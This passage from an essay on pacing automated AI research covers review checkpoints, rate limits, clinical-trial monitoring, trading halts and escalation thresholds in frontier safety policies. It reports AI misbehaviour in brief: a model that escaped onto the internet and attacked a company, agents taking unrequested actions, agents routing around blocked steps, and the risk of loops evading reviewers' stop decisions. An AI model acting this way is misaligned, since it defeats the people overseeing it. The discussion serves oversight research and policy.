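Nobody has yet tried the Socratic Pause in a controlled study. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest comparing it with unrestricted use of AI, an ordinary checklist and a delay of the same length, to see which group of researchers best catches a planted error. The comparison with the delay would be especially useful because it would show whether the questions help or people just need time. They also warn that the steps could become a formality, for instance if researchers ask the AI system to justify its own proposal.

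Like the AutoResearchClaw score, the five steps test whether a contribution is sound. A dangerous method that works as described could pass all of them. Checking whether the research is legitimate, a question some critics of Asilomar wanted to discuss, would require a sixth step.

### What turns delay into deliberation

A reviewer first needs to see the right information. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. The rate fell to 43.3% for those who saw the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% for those who saw the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps. A fourth group saw the same facts as the log and a sentence explaining what the action would lead to, and approved 24.2%.

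The volunteers were unpaid and each group had only 20 people, so the last improvement might be due to chance. The overall drop is more convincing. The explanation also added little time, since the typical decision took 33 seconds with it and 16 with the short description. But it didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. The log group and the explanation group each approved 7 of 30 such requests. A research loop produces long chains of this kind, so its reviewers would probably need more than a one-sentence summary.

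Reviewers may also have far more to read. An automated system called FARS started in February 2026 and wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a dashboard for the first 103 of these papers. It displays their scores, recurring weaknesses and changing topics, and picks out unusual papers for people to read. This would help a reviewer who can't read everything, but the dashboard measures quality and novelty, not hazard, so a dangerous paper that stood out would look promising.

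Expertise helps people understand what they see, but it doesn't ensure that they notice a problem. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which 48 participants made diagnoses with an AI system that became less reliable as they went along. Afterwards, only six said they had noticed. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable.

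One remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI system's advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who did this were less likely to copy bad advice. The benefit was concentrated in the cases where the advice was wrong. In the diagnosis experiment, however, half of the participants also made their own assessment first, and they were no more likely than the rest to notice the decline. Judging first may help people spot one wrong recommendation without helping them spot a gradual change.

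Other ways of forcing people to think have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts. Some had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider "what if" questions, some did both and some did neither.

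People asked about assumptions were more accurate than those asked "what if" questions, but not significantly more accurate than those asked no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the questions about assumptions were linked to lower accuracy than no questions. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful. A company that chose its checkpoint questions based on what reviewers liked could easily choose badly. On this evidence, asking reviewers to write down their own view before they open the AI system's summary is more likely to help than adding questions afterwards.

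A reviewer's attention is wasted if they can only decide how the project continues. When NORA asked for a key to an outside database of ground elevations, the researcher sensibly refused and pointed it to elevation data it already had, and the project went on. Anthropic reports that Claude, too, usually finds another route when the automated check blocks an action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For hazardous research, reviewers also need the option to end the project, and the loop must not look for a way around that decision.

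People who have the authority to stop an agent don't always use it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, let some participants set their own rules for an agent before it started work. For each type of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The agent later tried to do things that nobody had requested, and people personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went through.

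Part of the reason may be that the person at the checkpoint usually wants the work to succeed. In Deep Research and NORA, the reviewer is the researcher who started the project. Berg was in the same position in 1971 and saw no real danger in his own laboratory's experiment, while Pollack, who had nothing to gain from it, objected at once. A researcher can be honest and careful about their own work, but unlike an outsider, they lose a project if they refuse to let it continue.

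### The committees that monitor clinical trials

Medicine has used this kind of checkpoint for decades. Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who don't run the trial and have no financial interest in its outcome. The trial's doctors and patients usually don't know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, but at planned points the committee sees the results for each group and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor, usually a company or public funder, formally makes the decision, but it rarely rejects advice to stop, because it would have to explain to regulators and ethics committees why the trial should continue.

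The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how a treatment can improve the measurement doctors are watching while killing some of their patients. In the 1980s, many doctors gave drugs to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, expecting that a steadier rhythm would prevent deaths. The trial tested this in patients whose heartbeats had already improved on the drugs. In April 1989, its monitoring committee found that patients were dying more often on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, and the trial stopped using them. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. A research loop that keeps whatever raises its score could go wrong in the same way, and a reviewer who saw only the score would miss it.

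Repeated planned reviews raise the chance of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect, a committee that tests for one once, at the usual 5% level, has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it tests five times at that level as the data build up, the chance rises to about 14%. Trials therefore often require much stronger evidence at early reviews than at the end. A committee overseeing a research loop would face the same problem, though it might reasonably accept more false alarms, because pausing software for a week does little harm.

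Most clinical trials keep running while the review committee meets, which is acceptable because a few more weeks seldom change much. A research loop with two-hour cycles would complete 84 more cycles in one week, so it should stop for the review. Early trials that raise the dose of a new drug step by step are a closer model. The next group of patients doesn't get the drug until reviewers have looked at the previous group's results, although those reviewers often include the trial's own doctors. A company could let a loop explore freely within an approved scope and require an outside committee's decision before it moved to a more capable model or released a method.

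A trial's monitoring committee also doesn't have to decide whether the trial should take place, because an ethics committee approves the plan, including which outcomes count, before the first patient joins. An automated loop chooses its next question as it goes, so an approval given at the start may soon cover work that nobody had in mind. A committee monitoring the loop would have to take on part of the ethics committee's job and check at each review whether this is still the project that people approved.

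## Rate limits on experiments, results and releases

A checkpoint works only while its reviewers can keep up. When an automated research loop produces results faster than reviewers can read them, the reviewers fall behind, read less carefully or let some results through unread. A rate limit holds output to a pace they can match, whether or not any single result looks worrying.

### When a backlog grows without limit

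Suppose results arrive at a rate of λ a week and reviewers clear them at a rate of μ a week. If λ is greater than μ, the backlog after *t* weeks is

*B* = (λ − μ) × *t*

and it keeps growing for as long as the two rates last. The clearing rate depends on the number of reviewers (*m*), the hours each of them gives a week (*h*) and the hours one result takes (*r*):

μ = *m* × *h* / *r*

If each result takes 20 reviewer-hours to check, ten reviewers who each spend eight hours a week can check four results a week. If an automated research loop produces five a week, the backlog reaches 52 results after a year, and a new result then waits 13 weeks for review.

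Capping the arrival rate of results, λ, just below the review rate, μ, doesn't help much, because results come in bursts and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest queueing model, a result spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) weeks waiting and being reviewed. If reviewers can clear four results a week, the average is one week when three arrive per week and ten weeks when 3.9 arrive. If one of those results contains the first warning of a hazard, the delay adds to the time to notice, *n*, and shortens the window for hesitation by the same amount.

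### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians faced this problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot.

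If a specialist needs 20 hours to review one manuscript, reviewing all 722 would take about 14,400 hours, or seven years of full-time work for one person. The model needed about 2,200 hours of thinking to produce them, counting each manuscript as one result, and a company can spread those hours over many computers. If 100 mathematicians each gave five hours a week, they would review 25 manuscripts a week and finish in just under seven months. But if OpenAI released a batch of this size every three months, about 56 manuscripts would arrive each week, and the backlog would grow by roughly 1,600 a year.

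OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. It is unclear whether a short delay would have kept the error out of the release. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, in which case waiting a few days would have been enough. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts with detecting the error, and if they were outsiders, publication exposed it.

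Reviewers also had to work out which manuscripts were worth their time. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one came with a computer-checked proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Such proofs reduce the checking time. About 42% of the main results in the release had one, written in Lean. If the same share of the manuscripts have one, that is about 303 manuscripts. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean code proves the manuscript's main result. If this takes four hours per manuscript instead of 20, the total falls by a third, from about 14,400 hours to 9,600.

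Four hours may be too little time to check the solution to a hard problem. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. Five physicists took from 26 October to 10 November to confirm that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

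A proof's paper and code can also differ. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) examined OpenAI's proof about the equations that describe moving fluids, and found that OpenAI's paper in one place states a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. Anders Hansen, the Cambridge researcher who led the work, thinks the code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But mathematicians learn from the paper and build on it, so a mistake in it could still spread.

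OpenAI had been more patient with its Yang–Mills proof than with the 722 manuscripts. It had a written proof on 9 September but held it back until the Lean version was finished on 16 October, according to a company statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should also have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first in October. A rule like that needs no fixed numerical limit, because results come out only as fast as someone can check them.

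### Four things to cap

A company, publisher or government can apply a cap at several points between the first experiment and the release.

| What the cap limits | How to enforce it | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per week | A quota in the software that shares out a company's chips; outsiders would need chip records or power readings | Rent chips elsewhere, label research as product work, or write more efficient code |
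| Experiments between reviews | A counter that stops the loop after a set number | Pack many tests into one "experiment", or start a second loop |
| Papers per author | A count of uploads from each account | Have co-authors take turns, or publish elsewhere |
| Time between model releases | An earliest date set by company policy, contract or law | Call a new model an update, or give it to selected customers first |

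A company can measure its computing use fairly easily, but a cap on computing allows more experiments as the research succeeds. If a loop like Karpathy's doubled the speed of training, it could run twice as many experiments on the same computing budget, and λ would double without anyone raising the cap. Capping the number of experiments instead avoids this, and the company can set that cap at the number its reviewers can clear.

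It also matters who can change the limit. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes an automated physics system in which a human researcher sets the budget and the software freezes it when a study starts. A supervising AI agent can still adjust some operating limits during the study. In a hazardous field, it would be safer if only a person could adjust them.

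Caps on papers and releases don't limit how fast experiments run. A company could run its automated research cycles at full speed for a year and publish everything when the cap ended, leaving reviewers with a year of results to assess at once.

### Two papers a month at arXiv

arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, has the largest cap on research papers now in force. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) writes in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026.

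Volunteer moderators screen each submission for junk but do not review it in depth. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts their number at 150 to 300, which works out to 135 to 269 submissions each in September. A volunteer who spent ten hours moderating that month would have had about two to four minutes per submission.

Since 1 October 2026, nobody may submit more than two papers in a calendar month. Before that, moderators decided for themselves when to limit someone, according to Gault (2026). A separate rule, which The Insider dates to 2024, allows each person at most three papers under review at once. Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit, because moderators have spent time on them. A joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations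 to get round the limit by having different co-authors submit.

Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). One month's total can't show how many there would have been without the cap. But a cap of two per person lets the total grow with the number of people submitting, which arXiv hasn't limited. If everyone kept to the cap, at least 21,076 people submitted in October.

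The cap may improve fairness more than it reduces volume. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks. Limiting the heaviest users can shorten that wait even if total submissions keep rising.

Counting uploads is also easier than judging their quality. In May, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI-written text with clear signs that they never checked it. Research integrity experts welcomed the bans but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

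Boboris calls the cap a stopgap, meant to give arXiv time to improve its moderation tools and work out good practice for authors who use AI. It is too early to tell whether arXiv will use the time well. SocArXiv, a smaller server for social science, used its time well. It turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators and partly to write a policy. Its director, Cohen (2026), reports that a subcommittee researched and drafted the policy, which SocArXiv released in March. The pause probably led to a policy because specific people were responsible for writing one.

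### Thirty days before a model release

Governments have started asking for time before AI models are released. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Thirty days is the maximum, so the order doesn't guarantee officials any particular amount of time.

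The framework also sets no limit on how often new models arrive. Suppose four companies each release a model every two months, and the government's testers work on one model at a time and need three weeks for each. Two models then arrive each month, but the testers can finish only about 1.4. If companies release after 30 days whether or not testing is finished, there will be no visible queue, but some models will reach the public only partly tested.

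Officials appear to have used some of the time they gained. That June, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to ensure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped to release it more widely a couple of weeks later.

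Outsiders can't tell how thorough those tests were or whether they changed anything. In November, officials were still declining to give details of the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A few weeks may be enough to test a model for dangers that officials already know how to measure. Deciding what to do about a new kind of danger would probably take longer, as it did in 1974.

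### Stock-market trading halts

Economists have studied compulsory pauses in stock trading far more closely than anyone has studied caps on research. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The two shorter halts apply only before 3.25 p.m.

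The 7% rule stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as COVID spread. On three of those days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, so the pauses didn't reverse the falls. The index didn't fall as much as 13% on any of the four days.

China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January the fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. The same thing happened on 7 January, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rules from the next day.

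Many economists suspected that circuit breakers have a "magnet effect". Traders who expect the market to close have a reason to sell before it does, and their selling pushes prices towards the limit. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out this argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a later paper by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, presents a model in which a halt rule can make prices more volatile and more likely to reach the limit.

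The evidence from real markets is mixed. Taiwan's exchange limited how far each share could move in a day. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay, 2003) found that prices there sped up as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. An industry group that reviewed the American halts of March 2020 saw little sign of such a magnet effect, although its members included the exchanges that run the halts. The spacing of the limits may explain some of the difference between China and the United States. After the first halt, the Chinese market was two percentage points from closing for the day, while the American market was six points from another 15-minute halt.

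Researchers might rush in the same way if they could see a cap coming, by running or publishing experiments before it took effect. arXiv left no time for this, because it announced its monthly limit on the day the limit began. Rushing would also do more lasting damage in research than in a market, because share prices can recover from a panic but a laboratory can't take back a dangerous method once it has released it.

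Research lacks some of the conditions that make trading halts workable. An American halt applies to every stock exchange in the country, so traders who obey it don't lose business to others who carry on, but a rival laboratory may ignore a research cap. Exchanges also have an index that measures a fall in prices second by second, while no comparable number tracks how close a line of research is to causing harm. A 15-minute halt may give traders enough time to read the news and reconsider their orders, but nobody could assess a new pathogen in that time.

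### The case against caps

A cap delays good results along with bad ones. If a loop would have found a treatment that saves 12,000 lives a year, each month of delay means 1,000 more deaths. Francis Black made a similar argument about cancer research at the first Asilomar meeting. A cap can also weaken defences if it slows the search for security flaws that attackers are looking for too.

Withholding results also prevents outsiders from checking them. While OpenAI was withholding its Yang–Mills proof, the independent group of mathematicians that advises it on releases called for the details to be released immediately. Yet the same group had objected to labs getting ahead of everyone else. It recommended that labs not try advanced problems on their internal models at all, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The two positions are compatible if the group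 objects to research that outsiders can neither do nor inspect, but a cap on publication alone would make that problem worse.

Work can also move to other outlets. SocArXiv's pause was partly meant to get researchers to take AI papers elsewhere. OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, five days after arXiv's cap began. Under that cap, a single submitter would have needed 361 months, or about 30 years, to post them all.

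Removing a rate limit doesn't always make research faster. When papers arrive faster than people can review them, a paper reporting a cure is delayed because it waits in the same queue as worthless ones. Careful authors who submitted to arXiv found this.

A cap can avoid much of the harm to useful work if it covers only work near an irreversible step. If a share *q* of results needs review, reviewers can keep up as long as *q* × λ < μ, where λ is the rate at which results arrive and μ is the rate at which reviewers can clear them. For a laboratory that produces 1,000 results a week and has reviewers who clear 25, this means fewer than 2.5% of results can need review. The laboratory could then run its research loops without a cap and limit only the methods it publishes, the organisms it makes or the models it releases. Reviewers could take urgent cures and defences first.

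Someone has to sort the results first, and sorting can fall behind as well. At six minutes each, 1,000 results a week would take 100 hours to sort. Software could do most of this, but it might miss a dangerous method split across several results. The laboratory also has to decide how close research can get to a dangerous result before a cap applies. For mirror-image bacteria, a cap would have to start well before anyone made a living cell.

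## Escalation thresholds set in advance

An escalation threshold lets people decide in advance how close research may come to a hazard. Automated research can run at full speed until a measurement reaches the threshold. This slows research less than a permanent rate limit would, but it works only if the measurement gives enough warning.

### The parts of a threshold rule

A complete rule has six parts. American stock-market halts have all of them, and so would a rule for an invented company whose AI models plan biology experiments:

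| Part | Stock-market halt | Invented biology company |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | Longest biology project a model can complete alone, in hours of expert work |
| Level | 7% | 8 hours |
| Measuring interval | Continuous | Every three months |
| Action | All trading stops | Experiments on pathogens stop |
| Who decides | Nobody, because the halt is automatic | A biosafety committee from outside the project |
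| Condition for resuming | 15 minutes pass | The committee accepts a containment plan |

It is easy to neglect how often progress toward a threshold is measured. Anthropic tracks the share of its AI research that Claude leads, meaning it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that this share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If a company had set a threshold of 5% and measured every six months, its first reading above the threshold could have been 26%.

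People also need to know what conditions would let them resume. In 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause without setting a condition for ending it, and the pause lasted about a year.

### Deliberating before the pressure starts

Setting a threshold in advance lets people do much of the deliberation before a warning comes. They can argue about what would be dangerous enough to justify stopping before anyone has a result to defend or a product to ship. When the warning comes, they only have to confirm the measurement and carry out the plan.

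Developers that set thresholds in advance can also prepare for them. Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) better than the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal for its biological weapons safeguards in October 2026. A month later, the company declared that it had reached the threshold for which it had promised such testing.

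A drawback of setting thresholds in advance is that people have to describe a hazard they haven't seen, and they may later disagree about whether an event fits the description. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model had escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, experts disagreed about whether it had crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports one suggestion that the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one giving deep control of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied that if this incident didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

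A threshold also can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of. Before Pollack objected, Berg saw no danger in putting SV40 into gut bacteria, so he could not have set a threshold for it. A good rule therefore leaves people free to stop for other reasons. In April 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy to state that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

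### Where to set the level

Suppose a capability doubles every *T* months. If it stands at level *c* today, it will reach *c* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* months. Let *C* be the level at which it becomes dangerous, and let *R* be the full response time, which covers noticing, deliberating and stopping. The trigger has to leave *R* months before the capability reaches *C*, so *c* × 2^(*R*/*T*) = *C*, and therefore

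*c* = *C* × 2^(−*R*/*T*)

Say the invented biology company thinks danger begins when a model can complete a 64-hour project, and the length of project that models can complete doubles every three months. The company may need three months to notice, because it tests quarterly, then four months to deliberate and two to stop. That makes *R* nine months, or three doublings, so the trigger should be set at 8 hours, which is 1/8 of the dangerous level.

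A slower response requires a far lower trigger. The NIH guidelines came 23 months after the Berg letter. With that response time, the trigger would be about 1/200 of the dangerous level, or 19 minutes of expert work. Few people would agree to halt research because a model could do 19 minutes of a biologist's job, but a response this slow has to begin before any measurement looks alarming.

The scientists of 1974 avoided the problem by stopping first. They took only 100 days to get from their meeting at MIT to the published request. At the same doubling time, a 100-day response would put the trigger at just under half the dangerous level.

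The formula is also sensitive to changes in pace. If the doubling time falls from three months to one and a half, the required fraction drops from 1/8 to 1/64, and the trigger from 8 hours to 1 hour. A company that kept the old trigger would have four and a half months to respond instead of nine.

Testing less often has a similar effect. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its maximum testing interval from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late and concluding that the shorter interval encouraged rushed tests. For the biology company, the same change would raise *R* to 12 months, so the company would need to halve its trigger to 4 hours. Better tests may justify the longer interval, but only if the company also lowers the trigger.

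Anthropic also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer because it couldn't confidently predict how large a buffer it needed. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, and at twice the rate of progress it lasts less than five.

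### Measuring the doubling time

In the biology example, the three-month doubling time was an assumption. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured how fast one real capability doubles. It times human experts on tasks that range from seconds to many hours, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length doubled every seven months in METR's original estimate, but about every three and a half months among models released in 2024 and 2025. The doubling time makes a large difference to the trigger:

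| Doubling time | Trigger if the response takes 9 months | Trigger if it takes 23 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (assumed in the biology example) | 1/8 | 1/203 |
| 3.5 months (METR, recent models) | 1/6 | 1/95 |
| 7 months (METR, original estimate) | 1/2.4 | 1/10 |

Task length does not measure danger. A model that can handle tasks twice as long may make a hazardous project cheaper without making any new hazard possible. Test scores can also greatly overstate practical ability. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that language models beat people on a reading test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. Some dangers also appear suddenly, without a smooth trend that would give warning. For example, a method for making a pathogen may not work at all until someone supplies the last step.

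Indicators also stop being useful once models pass nearly every task in a test, because the test can no longer show whether the models are getting closer to a dangerous level. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated from other scores that Claude Mythos could handle tasks of about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's collection took 30. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had also reached their ceiling, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

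### What three companies have promised

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and at least twelve AI developers have published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* all set thresholds for automated AI research. The OpenAI column shows the threshold for Critical, the higher of its two levels.

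| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Trigger based on ability | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | A "superhuman research-scientist" agent | AI could do the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at similar cost |
| Trigger based on speed | "Double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, plausibly because of automation | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |
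| Promised action | Security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests and an externally reviewed report | Halt development until the company has specified strong enough safeguards | Tighter security and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |

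OpenAI also has a lower threshold, High, for models that help each of its researchers as much as a capable engineer would. Models that reach it require stricter security. Google DeepMind applies its safety reviews to large internal deployments as well as public releases, which matters because a research loop can run inside a company for months before any release.

Only OpenAI promises an outright stop, and that promise has weak points. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company had not yet said how it would respond to Critical capabilities, so nobody could say what would let work resume. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk.

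Anthropic promises to delay development only in some circumstances. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay then lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second condition is unrelated to the hazard, so Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, describes the policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

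### Triggers defined by speed

A trigger based on speed suits the tempo problem because faster research directly shortens the lead time. When the trigger is met, the company also learns that its other thresholds are now too high, since it set them assuming a slower doubling time. But people can confirm a faster pace only after it has lasted for a while.

OpenAI calls its speed criterion a lagging indicator. The criterion requires new model generations to arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, and to keep doing so for "several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of that pace, so a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means three months, three more generations will have arrived before OpenAI meets the criterion, which is 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Another seven generations would arrive during a deliberation as long as the 1974 moratorium,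 unless OpenAI stopped first, as it has promised.

Anthropic's doubling criterion gives an earlier warning, but a real crossing is harder to distinguish from noise. METR spent about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes values below and above the doubling threshold. More data would narrow it but would take months to collect.

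Whether a threshold is crossed also depends on what it measures. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but the models improved only 1.9 times as fast. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold refers to progress in capabilities, not productivity. Self-reports are a poor basis for a rule, but a threshold of doubled productivity would have required action much earlier.

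Anthropic can also declare the threshold met if it expects a doubling, before observing one. This avoids the lag but makes the rule depend on forecasts, which have recently been too low. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI have applied their thresholds

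Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research several times as its models approached it. From March 2025, its policy included a lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic concedes that earlier, more measurable thresholds might be sensible.

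In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition of dramatic acceleration. The threshold would not be met if AI made research much faster but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. This change is reasonable, since lead time depends on the actual pace of progress, but it could hide how much of that pace depended on AI. If the other factors stopped getting worse, progress could accelerate suddenly, with less warning than the earlier wording might have given.

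Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

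On 9 November Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision, only a paragraph in the documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing. An earlier version of that paragraph had warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November Anthropic added that this had already happened, an admission that went beyond the hypothetical risks companies usually list in such documents.

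Soon after the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard first. The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* describes an experimental rule that bars Anthropic from using a new frontier model for research on more capable AI, but not for safety research, during the first 14 days after training.

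Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to do either, so how much the threshold contributed is hard to tell. The delay also has no measurable condition for resuming. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports only that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Six weeks is about a fifth of the time between the Berg letter and Asilomar. That could be enough for security work already under way, but probably not for a public decision about whether to build the next model.

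OpenAI has applied a threshold under similar uncertainty, but for cyberattacks rather than automated research. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet its Critical level. It said that this and the July attack had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. In another statement, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Under that standard, uncertainty is a reason to act, whereas Anthropic's February judgement had let uncertainty count in the model's favour. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised for more capable models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

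### False alarms and misses

A low trigger produces more false alarms and a high one more misses. Suppose a needless pause costs *F*, a missed hazard costs *M*, and the hazard is real with probability *p*. If a pause would prevent all the harm, it is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a needless pause, people should pause whenever the chance of real danger exceeds 1%.

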